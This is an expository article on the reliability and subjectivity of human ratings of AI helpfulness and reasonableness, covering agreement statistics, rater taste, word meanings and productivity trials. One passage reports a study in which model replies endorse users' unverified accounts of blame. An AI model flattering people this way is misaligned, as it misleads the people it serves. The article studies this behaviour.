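# Rater reliability and subjectivity in human evaluations of AI helpfulness and reasonableness

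## What a helpfulness rating measures and how its reliability is expressed

Human evaluation means asking people to judge the output of an AI system. Developers and researchers use it to compare generative models, which produce text, code or images in response to a request, called a prompt. A program can check some output, such as a sum or a piece of code. Advice, explanation and conversation can't be checked this way, so developers ask people which answer is more helpful, more reasonable or better overall. Companies use these judgments to choose between versions of a model and as training data, and public leaderboards use them to rank models.

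Raters are the people who judge the answers, whether they are crowd workers, experts or ordinary users. Two raters who read the same pair of answers often choose differently, and the same rater may choose differently on another day. This problem is much older than AI. In the 1920s the American psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out how to turn people's judgements into a scale for things that can't be measured physically, such as the excellence of handwriting or the seriousness of crimes. British exam boards later adopted his method to compare candidates' scripts, and studies of AI models now use much of the same method.

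### How a comparison runs

The public website Arena, formerly called LMArena, offers a very simple version. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before seeing the models' names. Visitors may also call a tie or reject both answers, and they decide for themselves what makes an answer better. The votes feed the site's leaderboards.

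Research teams usually fix more in advance. They choose the prompts, collect one response from each model, hide which model wrote which, shuffle the order and recruit the raters. These evaluations are often small. In the human check in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), for example, three non-expert raters judged 150 pairs of responses, and a majority vote decided whether a newly trained model had won, tied or lost against its predecessor. Other teams ask for scores. For *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), ten evaluators with graduate-level education in science and engineering saw both responses and scored each from 1 to 10 on six criteria. Unlike a simple choice, scores show how far apart the rater judged the two responses to be.

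The usual summary is the win rate, the share of decisive comparisons in which raters prefer one model's response. If 150 comparisons give 72 votes for model A, 48 for model B and 30 ties, A's win rate is 72 out of 120, or 60%. Counting each tie as half a win for both models would give 58%, so readers need to know how ties were counted. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) follows the common rule, leaving ties out and reporting them separately as a tie rate. A measured win rate estimates the true win rate, which is the rate across all the prompts and raters the study is meant to represent. The preference margin, written δ, is the distance between the true win rate and 50%. If A's true win rate is 60%, δ is 10 percentage points.

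Raters differ in how close two responses must be before they call them a tie. Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, a review of how British exam boards compare their standards, notes that a wide enough middle category virtually guarantees that a study will find no difference between the boards. None of the paired-comparison studies he reviews allowed ties. Judges who could not tell two scripts apart were sometimes told to toss a coin.

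### Why helpfulness has no answer key

A tenant writes to a chatbot: "My landlord is keeping my deposit because of a scratched floor. What should I do?" Response A is four sentences long and includes a polite message that the tenant can send at once. Response B is a page long and explains ordinary wear and tear, lists the evidence to gather and describes how a court claim would proceed. A tenant who wants the matter settled tonight will find A more helpful, while one who expects a fight will prefer B. Neither tenant is mistaken, and no further fact about the two texts would show otherwise. By contrast, a rater who preferred 398 to 408 as the answer to "What is 17 times 24?" would be wrong.

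The tenants are invented, but people who work with preference data see the same pattern. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of models trained to predict human preferences, observes that some people favour concise answers and others long ones, and that people can disagree about the same pair of responses even when judging only usefulness. Of the written reasons in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of such judgements, 49.4% contain words to do with correctness, 49.5% contain words to do with coherence, and 31.2% mention the response's length. These keyword counts are crude, but they show that raters consider several features, though not how a rater weighed one against another.

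Raters can report few ties and still apply different standards. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) examined Arena votes on creative and everyday prompts where technical accuracy was not the point. Voters expressed a clear preference in 78.8% of cases, but the paper found no unified preference behind the votes.

How much of this disagreement is error depends on the task. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, arrange labelling tasks on a scale. Counting the words in a document has one right answer, so any other answer is an error. Sorting images into well-defined classes leaves some ambiguity. Deciding whether a remark is sexist draws on the rater's own experience and beliefs, so reasonable people will differ, and Kraus and Kroll want researchers to keep those differences as data. A helpfulness rating can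 involve judgments from across this scale but records them as a single choice. Suppose a rater prefers Response B because it is thorough, but overlooks that it misstates the deadline for a court claim. A second reader could correct the oversight, but the preference for thoroughness isn't an error.

### Reliability, validity and two kinds of agreement

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it on the same thing. Validity is whether the measurement captures what its users say it captures. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly reliable but wrong. A thermometer whose readings vary at random cannot be usefully accurate, so reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient.

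Trying to increase reliability can even reduce validity. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a UCLA group that classified television programmes by their violence and worked hard to get its coders to agree. The coders did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

A person can like a response that does not help. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) compared the step-by-step plans that people preferred for answering mathematics and trivia questions with the plans that led users to better results. Preferences did not accurately predict which plans helped, whether help was measured by accuracy, time taken or a combination. Those preferences could be entirely repeatable and a good guide to what people like, yet still be a poor guide to usefulness. Whether they are a valid measure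 therefore depends on which of the two a study claims to have measured.

Reliability can mean inter-rater agreement, which is how often different raters give the same judgement on the same item, or test–retest agreement, which is how often one rater repeats the same judgement on the same item later. Test–retest agreement can be perfect even when inter-rater agreement is zero. If one rater always picks the shorter of two responses and another always picks the longer, each would repeat every choice a month later, but they would never agree on a pair of unequal length. Low inter-rater agreement can therefore come from raters who are careless, changeable, or steady in their opposite tastes, and finding out which requires asking the same raters again.

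### Kappa, and why it can fall to zero

Raw agreement flatters raters, because people who guess will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which the two raters would agree if each assigned labels at random, in the proportions they actually used. A chance-corrected score of 0 means the raters agreed as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they agreed perfectly. A negative score means they agreed less often than chance would predict.

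Suppose two raters compare the same 100 pairs of responses. Each chooses Response A in 50 pairs and Response B in the other 50, and they agree on 70 pairs. By chance, both would choose A in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of pairs and both would choose B in another 25%, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, which is less reassuring than 70% agreement. The raters would get about the same result if they agreed on 40 pairs and each tossed a coin for the other 60, since the coins would match about 30 times.

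Chance agreement rises when raters give nearly every item the same verdict, so kappa can be close to zero even when they almost always agree. In *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of how AI assistants use what they remember about a person's preferences, two people checked the test materials. When they judged whether 400 requests were natural and answerable, one accepted 397 and the other 394, and they never rejected the same request. They agreed on 97.75% of the requests, but two people who accept that often would agree on 97.77% by chance, so kappa was −0.010. On another question, one checker accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199, which gives 99.5% agreement and a kappa of exactly zero. Verdicts were more evenly split on which candidate replies were acceptable, and there agreement was lower, at 87.72%, but kappa was higher, at 0.728.

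Statisticians have known about this paradox of high agreement and low kappa since at least 1990, and several remedies are in use. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts reviewed a set of labels, the great majority of which were "correct". The experts agreed 92.6% of the time but kappa was 0.067, so the study added a prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK). With two categories, PABAK is twice the observed agreement minus one, which amounts to assuming that raters would agree 50% of the time by chance. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) drops Cohen's kappa for its lopsided data and instead reports raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1.

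If the check was meant to find bad requests, the near-zero kappa for the 400 requests is more informative than the PABAK of 0.955, because the two checkers never agreed that a request was bad. Lu and colleagues rightly conclude that agreement on the dominant category does not establish agreement on the exceptions. The low kappa is therefore not enough to show that the statistic is flawed.

In pairwise comparisons, kappa also depends on how the analyst labels the verdicts. Suppose two raters each prefer model X in 90 of 100 pairs and agree on 86 pairs. With the labels "X" and "Y", chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and kappa is 0.22. If the same verdicts are labelled "left" and "right", with X on the left in half the pairs, each rater picks left about half the time, so chance agreement drops to about 50% and kappa rises to about 0.72. The second kappa is higher because it gives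 the raters credit for agreeing that X is generally better, which the first excludes. A kappa is therefore close to uninterpretable without the raw agreement and the proportion of verdicts each rater gave to each label.

### More raters, and scores in place of choices

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters who sort items into unordered categories. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and allows missing ratings, which matters because few studies have every rater judge every item. It equals one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and the analyst chooses how much each disagreement counts. On a five-point scale, for example, a disagreement between 1 and 5 can count far more than one between 1 and 2.

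The standard measure of reliability for numerical scores is the intraclass correlation, which expresses reliability as a share of the variance (the spread) in the scores. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews of grant applications in Norway. They explain that a value of 0.75 means that 75% of the variance in the ratings comes from the applications and 25% from everything else, such as the reviewers and the circumstances.

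*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) includes human ratings of how appropriately language learners had expressed themselves. Differences between responses contributed a variance of 0.871, raters' general strictness or leniency 0.145, and everything else (raters' particular reactions to particular responses, plus error) 0.391. If only the ranking of the responses matters, strictness is left out, and one rater's reliability is 0.871 / (0.871 + 0.391) = 0.69, which measures consistency. Averaging three raters divides the 0.391 by three and raises the reliability to 0.87. If the actual level of the score matters, for instance because there is a pass mark, strictness is added to the denominator and the single-rater figure falls to 0.62, which measures absolute agreement. Both kinds of figure are intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs), so readers need to know which one a paper reports.

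A rater's correlation with human marks does not show how severe the rater is. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), several model judges (language models that rate in place of people) marked the same 977 Brazilian exam essays, each out of 1,000 points. Their average severity differed by as much as 219 points, although their correlations with the human marks all fell between 0.47 and 0.56.

An intraclass correlation also depends on how much the responses vary in quality. If two raters always score within three points of each other, their coefficient will be near 1 when the responses range from very bad to excellent. If the responses all deserve between 70 and 74, the coefficient may fall towards zero even though the raters' scores are just as close. Comparisons between two strong models tend to produce batches with this kind of narrow range.

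### What goes into a single rating

All of these coefficients summarise disagreement without separating its causes. To separate them, it helps to write one rating as a sum:

rating = response quality + rater level + rater taste for this response + occasion effect + occasion effect specific to this response + residual error

Response quality needs the most careful definition, because helpfulness has no answer key. Here it means the average rating that the response would receive from everyone in the relevant population of raters, over many occasions. Bramley similarly defines the scale value of an exam script as an average across judges. Quality therefore depends on both the response and the population, so the quality of Response B may rise if the population changes from tenants to lawyers, even if its text stays the same.

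Rater level is a person's general tendency to score high or low. Rater taste is a person's stable preference for some kinds of response over others, such as thorough over brief ones. An occasion effect is a temporary change in judgement caused by something like mood, fatigue or the time of day. It enters the sum twice because it can shift all of a rater's scores, as when someone in a bad mood may mark everything down, or only some of them, as when a tired rater may mark down only long responses. Residual error is whatever remains, such as the effect of a misclick or a misread sentence.

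Hesselberg and colleagues adopt Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's scheme, which distinguishes level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise. For helpfulness ratings, "taste" is a better term than "pattern noise", since a rater who consistently prefers short answers would hardly consider that preference noise. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* applied the scheme to two commonsense tests for AI and found both level and pattern noise in the human labels. The noise was enough to shift the estimated performance of systems such as ChatGPT, often by statistically significant margins.

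A study cannot always estimate all six terms separately. If every rater judges every response once, taste, the response-specific occasion effect and residual error are combined in a single estimate. Repeating the ratings on another day separates taste, which persists, from the other two, which do not, but it cannot separate those two from each other. *Reliability of health-related quality-of-life assessments made by older adults and significant others* had raters assess several states of health in three separate interviews, and its large residuals could still reflect either passing reactions to particular cases or error. Separating these would require repeated ratings within one sitting, but raters tend to remember what they have just read.

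### What cancels in a comparison and what does not

Now let one rater judge Responses A and B in one sitting. Write *q* for quality, *L* for level, *T* for taste, *M* for the general mood of the occasion, *S* for the occasion effect specific to a response, and *e* for residual error. The two ratings are

A: *q*A + *L* + *T*A + *M* + *S*A + *e*A

B: *q*B + *L* + *T*B + *M* + *S*B + *e*B

and the difference between them is

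(*q*A − *q*B) + (*T*A − *T*B) + (*S*A − *S*B) + (*e*A − *e*B)

When a rater compares two responses, the rater's overall level and general mood cancel out because they add the same amount to each side. A severe rater and a lenient one can disagree by 25 points about what each response deserves and still agree about which is better. Bramley sets out this derivation for exam judges, following work by David Andrich in 1978, and points out that the design of the task removes these effects without any statistical correction. Thurstone had noticed the effect of mood half a century before Andrich, observing that a judge places both objects high in a "generous" mood and both low in a "mean" one.

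A rater's taste does not cancel out when they compare two responses, and neither does a mood that favours one kind of response. The table shows how one rater scores the two replies to the tenant on a 100-point scale. The rater is strict, likes thorough answers, and is tired and irritable that evening.

| | Response A (short) | Response B (long) | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response quality | 70 | 64 | +6 |
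| Rater level (strict) | −15 | −15 | 0 |
| General mood (irritable) | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| Taste (likes thoroughness) | −4 | +5 | −9 |
| Occasion effect specific to the response (too tired for long texts) | +3 | −4 | +7 |
| Residual error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rating | 46 | 42 | +4 |

Strictness and irritability lower both ratings by 23 points, so they don't affect the comparison. Without taste or tiredness, the rater would prefer A by 6 points, in line with the population. Taste alone puts B ahead by 3, so the rater would choose B after a good night's sleep. Tiredness puts A ahead again. The rater's evening preference matches the population's only because the effects of taste and tiredness happened to offset each other.

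Choices also carry residual error, so the gap determines only the probability of a choice, which can be calculated with Thurstone's law of comparative judgement. If error has a standard deviation of 10 points on each response, the difference between two responses has a standard deviation of about 14 (10 times the square root of 2). A gap of +6 then makes A the winner about 66% of the time. For the rested rater, with a gap of −3, the figure is 42%, and for the tired one, at +4, it is 61%. Across many raters with opposing tastes, these deviations partly average out, but disagreement about taste still moves the win rate towards 50%, even when it favours neither model on average. If the difference in taste between A and B varies from rater to rater with a standard deviation of 12 points, A's overall win rate falls from 66% to 63%.

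Ordinary study designs quite easily break the conditions for this cancellation. If different raters score A and B, the full difference between their levels remains in the comparison. For example, if the strict rater in the table scores A and someone 10 points more lenient than average scores B, level alone moves the comparison 25 points in B's favour, although A is truly better by 6 points. If one rater scores A on Monday and B on Friday, changes in general mood affect the comparison. An option to reject both responses also lets level affect the win rate, since a strict rater will use it more often and so remove more comparisons.

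Variation in a rater's strictness can distort scores more than choices. The sum above treats strictness as a fixed number of points, but *LLM Judges as Raters* found that the severity of model judges changed with the quality of the essay. Some raters may similarly keep all their scores between 60 and 80. That shrinks the difference between two scores but doesn't change their order, so the rater's choice stays the same.

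Showing two responses side by side affects how raters judge them. Thurstone described "simultaneous contrast", in which a tall person looks taller next to a short one. Raters may also favour whichever response they read first. They can do this with perfect consistency, so no reliability coefficient will reveal it. To keep this preference from helping either model, the team counterbalances the responses by varying their order and screen position.

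*JudgmentBench* (2026) provides good evidence that comparing outputs works better in practice than scoring them. Researchers prepared outputs at known levels of quality and asked raters to recover the order, either by choosing between two outputs or by scoring them against a rubric written by experts. The rank correlation with the true order was 0.908 for choices and 0.150 for rubric scores, and the median time was 1.92 minutes for a choice and 4.73 for a rubric. Individual choices favoured the better output only 66.9% of the time, so the accurate ranking came from combining many of them. It is hard to say how much of the advantage comes from cancelling out differences in raters' strictness, because a rubric differs from a choice in other ways too. The researchers also built the differences in quality into the outputs, which makes the test easier than comparing two good answers that differ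 mainly in style.

A comparison of two such answers mostly measures the rater's taste. According to Bramley, the method's validity depends on judges sharing, to some extent, an idea of what makes a script better. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, attach the same condition to their claim that a judge's leniency does not matter. Examiners in one subject get that shared idea from a syllabus and years of practice, but people asked which chatbot answer is more helpful usually have only the word "helpful" to guide them.

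## What raters mean by helpful, rational and reasonable

When a question gives raters only one word to go on, each rater has to decide what it means. Psychologists have studied "reasonable" more closely than "helpful", usually by contrasting it with "rational". In economics, a rational person pursues their own preferences as effectively as possible. In law, a reasonable person also considers other people and the circumstances. In everyday speech, people often seem to use the two words interchangeably, and Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues (2020), in *Folk standards of sound judgment*, tested whether they do.

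### Rational and reasonable in ordinary use

In one study, 239 online workers wrote down the first three words that came to mind for people who behave rationally and for people who behave reasonably. The lists overlapped a good deal. "Reasonable" was among the most common descriptions of rational people, as "rational" was of reasonable people, and workers described both as thoughtful, calm and intelligent. But they also described rational people as logical, analytical and unemotional, and reasonable people as honest, kind and fair. Another 241 workers expected a rational person to search through every option for the best one, and a reasonable person to be more willing to settle for an acceptable one.

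Published text shows a similar split between "rational" and "reasonable". Grossmann and colleagues had coders who did not know the hypothesis sort the 100 nouns that most often follow each word in over five billion words of online news. Nouns about abstract or personal attributes made up 33% of those after "rational" and 6% of those after "reasonable". Nouns that depend on context, such as "precaution", made up 4% and 40% respectively. The pattern was the same in US Supreme Court opinions and in Spanish, Portuguese and Russian texts. It was less clear in American soap operas, where the difference in abstract nouns (36% against 23%) was not statistically significant.

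News writers also tended to write "the rational thing to do" but "a reasonable thing to do", as though several actions could be reasonable at once. In a pairwise comparison, a rater who finds both responses reasonable must still pick one, and will probably choose for some other reason.

The experiments used simple economic games. In the Dictator Game, one player receives $10 and decides how much to give to a stranger, who must accept. Participants expected a reasonable person to give 7 to 20% more than a rational person would. The wording had a much larger effect when each participant answered for both words, accounting for 9.5% of the relevant variance in one sample and 28% in another. It accounted for 2.7% when 986 participants each saw only one word. Rating studies normally use one word, so the 2.7% figure is the better guide for them.

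Effects on people's own choices were even smaller. Participants offered an average of $4.28 after recalling a reasonable action and $3.96 after recalling a rational one.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players do best together if both cooperate, but each gains by defecting. Of 387 participants, 303 expected a reasonable person to cooperate, but only 190 expected a rational person to.

### What "more reasonable" would measure

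Suppose an office worker receives a $1,000 bonus for a project she finished with a temporary colleague. The colleague has since left, does not know about the bonus and has no legal claim to it. She asks a chatbot what to do. Reply A advises her to keep the money, because she owes him nothing and would gain nothing by sharing. Reply B advises her to send him $400, because he did much of the work. This is a Dictator Game with a larger stake. Raters who share the folk standards that Grossmann and colleagues found would tend to call A more rational and B more reasonable, though neither contains a mistake.

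If raters here were asked to choose the "more reasonable" reply, their choices would mostly measure how much weight each model gives to people outside the conversation. Readers might well think the results measure how soundly the models reason.

The Prisoner's Dilemma figures give a rough idea of how much the choice of word could matter. If raters compared a model that always advises cooperation with one that always advises defection, and chose as the 387 participants did, the cooperative model's win rate would be 78% for "reasonable" and 49% for "rational". This probably overstates the effect, because the participants answered for both words and were predicting behaviour rather than rating advice.

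The rater's position matters too. Grossmann and colleagues asked 291 people whom they would want in negotiations, legal disputes and management decisions, for instance whether they would prefer an attorney known as very rational or one known as very reasonable. People tended to want the rational one for themselves and the reasonable one for the other side. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice is in effect choosing their own adviser, while a hired rater reads the exchange as an outsider. If the preference carries over to chatbots, the office worker might prefer Reply A while most raters prefer Reply B.

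However, "reasonable" and "kind" differ in meaning. When one player cooperated, was betrayed and then retaliated in the next round, participants judged the retaliation reasonable but not kind. A model that always urged generosity would therefore not always be rated the most reasonable.

Some groups distinguish between rational and reasonable more sharply than others. In Pakistan, Grossmann and colleagues repeated the Dictator Game questions with about 600 people. Rural barterers and street merchants clearly expected a reasonable person to give more than a rational one. Among bank employees the difference was smaller and not statistically significant, and across the whole sample it shrank with education. Highly educated experts and a broader crowd might therefore answer the same question about reasonableness differently. *Metajudgment*, a review of these folk standards, describes them as largely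 consistent across societies and finds that the situation determines which one a person applies. A rater may therefore switch standards between a prompt about money and one about a friend.

Legal scholars face a further ambiguity in the word "reasonable", which *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) illustrates with a spill in a grocery store. A reasonable time to clean it up could mean the time stores usually take or the time they ought to take. Raters can likewise call a reply reasonable because most people would give it or because they think people should.

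### Three meanings of "helpful"

"Helpful" has no such body of experiments behind it, but it is at least as ambiguous. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that one rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the practice of training models on such judgements.)

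Imagine that someone writes: "I didn't get the job. That's the fourth rejection this year." One model explains why employers often turn down good candidates, another offers comfort, and another drafts an email asking for feedback. Suppose a third of raters hold each meaning of "helpful" and rank the replies like this:

| Meaning of "helpful" | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | Explanation | Email | Comfort |
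| Supportive | Comfort | Explanation | Email |
| Actionable | Email | Comfort | Explanation |

Two thirds of the raters prefer the explanation to the email, two thirds prefer the email to the comfort, and two thirds prefer the comfort to the explanation. Every rater has a clear and consistent opinion, but no ranking of the three models fits these results. This cycle is known as Condorcet's paradox. A study that included only two of the models would find a win rate of 67% and miss the cycle. The rankings here are contrived to produce it, but the winner can still depend on who is rating when raters' meanings are mixed less neatly.

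Developers have sometimes deliberately left the meaning of "helpful" open. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at the AI company Anthropic largely let crowd workers use their own intuitions about what was helpful, though they told them that lying is not. Roughly 20 workers supplied about 80% of the crowd data, so the definition of helpfulness came mostly from a very small group. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how researchers at DeepMind, also in 2022, asked raters whether a reply had broken specific rules, such as a ban on financial advice. A narrow rule leaves less room for interpretation but captures much less of what makes a reply useful.

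### Why repeat tests miss differences in meaning

Asking the same question twice can expose raters who have no real opinion or who make one up on the spot, but not those who always read "helpful" as "informative", because, as Ghafouri and colleagues note, they may answer very consistently.

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Half of the participants judged animals and half judged US politicians. Each person saw every question twice in one session and gave the same answer 88% of the time, though memory may have raised that figure. Two people picked at random agreed only 50% of the time. From the patterns of answers, Marti and colleagues estimated that at least ten to thirty distinct versions of each concept exist in the population. Participants also overestimated how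 many others would agree with them, so raters are unlikely to report such differences themselves. The study did not test the word "helpful", but an evaluative word seems unlikely to have a more uniform meaning than "finch".

Finding differences in what raters mean by a word like "helpful" requires other methods. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend studying how raters interpret the criteria and testing whether a question works the same way for different groups.

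To learn how people understand a question, survey researchers use cognitive interviews, in which they ask people what they took the question to mean and how they arrived at their answer. *How participants report their health status* (Garbarski, Dykema and colleagues, 2017) used such interviews to compare how people of different ethnicity, gender, age and education answer a question about their own health. An evaluation team could interview a few raters in the same way before collecting any votes.

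People do not always know why they make the choices they do, though. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) had 50 people make 750 choices about which of two emails they would rather have AI help to draft. Afterwards the participants ranked urgency as the most important factor, but their choices correlated with the effort of writing the email and hardly at all with urgency. Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion. That is too strong, because the participants ranked effort (average rank 2.18) just behind urgency (2.06). The result is still a good reason to check what raters say in interviews against what they choose.

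Statistical tests look for the differences in the ratings themselves. One starting point is the many-facet Rasch model, which *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies to the evaluation of language models. Adapted to ratings of chatbot replies, it has the form

log odds of score *k* over score *k* − 1 = level of the reply − difficulty of the question − severity of the rater − difficulty of step *k*

The model places replies, questions and raters on one scale. It assumes that each question is equally difficult for everyone, which an analyst can test by estimating the difficulty separately for each group. If nurses and programmers give the same replies similar scores for accuracy and clarity, but nurses give them lower scores for helpfulness, then the helpfulness question works differently in the two groups. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning.

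A constant gap of this kind would cancel out in a comparison of two models, just as a rater's strictness does. A gap that depends on the kind of reply is more damaging. If nurses' helpfulness scores rise with warmth and programmers' scores rise with detail, the two groups can prefer different models. Factor analysis can reveal this by comparing, across groups, how the answers to several questions vary together.

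Such a result has two possible explanations. The nurses may mean something different by "helpful", or they may mean the same thing and think that warmth helps more. Ghafouri and colleagues want teams to distinguish between these explanations because they call for different remedies. A team should rewrite a question that people read differently, but preserve a real difference in values. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, and an interview will often be the only way to do so.

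### What a single overall score conceals

Even raters who agree on a meaning must weigh several qualities against each other. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, warned early on that a single overall score hides how raters weigh them. One group of crowd workers marked 900 texts for ten types of error, and a separate group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A regression then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered the score the most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's request lowered it much less, so a model could make more of them and still score well.

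Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models sound more or less assertive. They checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error and found that crowd workers missed more factual errors when the text sounded confident. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, though that figure alone doesn't show which caused which. The models date from 2023 and today's make different errors, but the weakness is in the raters, so it may well persist.

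Splitting "helpful" into separate questions only partly solves the problem. When Hosking and colleagues showed workers a response written for a different prompt, the workers marked it down for factual errors as well as for irrelevance. Their general impression of the response apparently influenced their answer to the specific question about factual errors.

A more recent study, *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), found differences in model behaviour that were barely reflected in helpfulness ratings. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Luna answer 2,991 Reddit posts from people venting or seeking advice, replying to each as itself, as a close friend and as a licensed therapist. Two model judges scored the replies on three behaviours: *Soothe* (comforting the person), *Reframe* (offering another way to see the situation) and *Endorse* (agreeing with the person's view of what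 happened and who is to blame). For example, a reply scores high on Endorse if it states as fact that someone's boss does not respect them when the person only suspects it.

The table shows how the friend and therapist replies differed from the default, in standard deviations, alongside lay people's helpfulness ratings of a smaller set.

| Persona | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse | Helpfulness (0–4) |
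|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.73 |
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 | 2.87 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 | 2.78 |

For the helpfulness ratings, 94 US adults each read one post and its three replies in random order, without knowing which persona had written which. There were 30 posts and 90 replies, with about three ratings per reply. Because a small study can miss a real difference, Chi and colleagues ran an equivalence test. They decided in advance to treat the friend and therapist personas as equivalent if their ratings differed by less than half a point. The estimated gap was 0.10 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.27, so the result met that standard. Half a point is a generous limit on this scale, but a limit of 0.30 would have led to the same conclusion.

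The result is weaker evidence of a blind spot than it first appears. Across all replies, friend and therapist differed on Endorse by only about 0.3 standard deviations, so even raters who cared a lot about endorsement might have moved the average only slightly. The averages can also be equal because some raters find agreement helpful and others find it unhelpful, so their ratings cancel out.

Chi and colleagues got more direct evidence by asking the lay raters to identify the behaviours. Most of them spotted endorsement in 18 of the 30 cases where two clinically trained annotators had both marked it (60%, confidence interval 42% to 75%). A single lay rater's reliability on endorsement was just 0.08. But the trained annotators reached a kappa of only 0.40 on it, so the standard for judging the lay raters is itself uncertain. The raters were also reading about other people's troubles. Chi and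 colleagues did not measure whether endorsement does harm, and they accept that it is sometimes right, for example when someone really has been treated unfairly.

### Felt help and measured help

People can also misjudge how much a tool has helped them with their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI tools, mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

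The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers logged the measured times themselves, task by task, so the trial compares their overall impression with their own records. Tasks averaged about two hours, which is long enough for such an impression to become inaccurate.

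Becker and colleagues warned against generalising the slowdown to other settings or later tools, and METR's own follow-up has since superseded that finding. METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, begun in August 2025, in which tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten returning developers and 4% less for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero (from 38% less to 9% more, and from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the speedup. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks for the same reason. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025.

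The update changes the estimate of how much AI helps, but it does not explain the gap of about 40 percentage points between what the original developers believed and what they had recorded. It is less clear how that gap affects comparisons between two models. The error cancels if people overestimate the help they get from both models equally, but it biases the comparison if they overestimate it more for the model that is more pleasant to use. METR's trial did not test this because it compared AI only with no AI.

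"Help" can mean faster work or more valuable work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median increase in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. Both answers can be true, since a researcher may use AI to build a dashboard in an hour that would once have taken days, but that the project hardly needed. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they knew how far the developers in the 2025 trial had overestimated their own gains.

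## Search judges at Bing: ratings that shift with the hour and the weekday

Detailed guidelines can narrow how raters interpret a question, but the ratings may still drift. In April 2021, staff at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, saw one of their quality metrics fall by nearly 1.5 points almost overnight, when it normally moved by about 0.1 points from day to day. The metric combined tens of thousands of labels a day from human judges. As far as the staff knew, nobody had changed the search engine, the judging system or the workload.

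*The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) traces the drop to a few days of labels, mostly from judges in a small number of countries. When Bing collected more labels, the metric returned to normal, so the search results had probably not become worse. A major religious festival, observed by many people in those countries, had begun just as the scores fell. Thomas and colleagues suggest that some judges were tired or hungry, but they did not interview any of them and accept that they will never know the cause. If Bing had been testing a new version of its search engine that week, staff could easily have blamed the new version.

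### From web pages to chatbots

The Bing judges rated web pages, not the output of generative models. Each judge saw a search query and a page and chose one of five labels, from "bad" to "perfect", considering qualities such as authority, recency and topicality. Thomas and colleagues converted the labels to a scale from 0 to 100, so each step is worth 25 points. The average rises by one point if 4% of the labels move up one step.

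Rating a chatbot is similar to rating search results, since in both tasks a person reads a request and gives one verdict on how well something answers it. Google's *An overview of our rater guidelines for Search* describes how raters compare two sets of results side by side and judge whether the pages are "a helpful match" for the query. Some companies supply both kinds of rater. According to Outlook Business, GlobalLogic, a contractor that had rated Google's search results for years, also began evaluating Google's AI products in 2023, including the Gemini chatbot.

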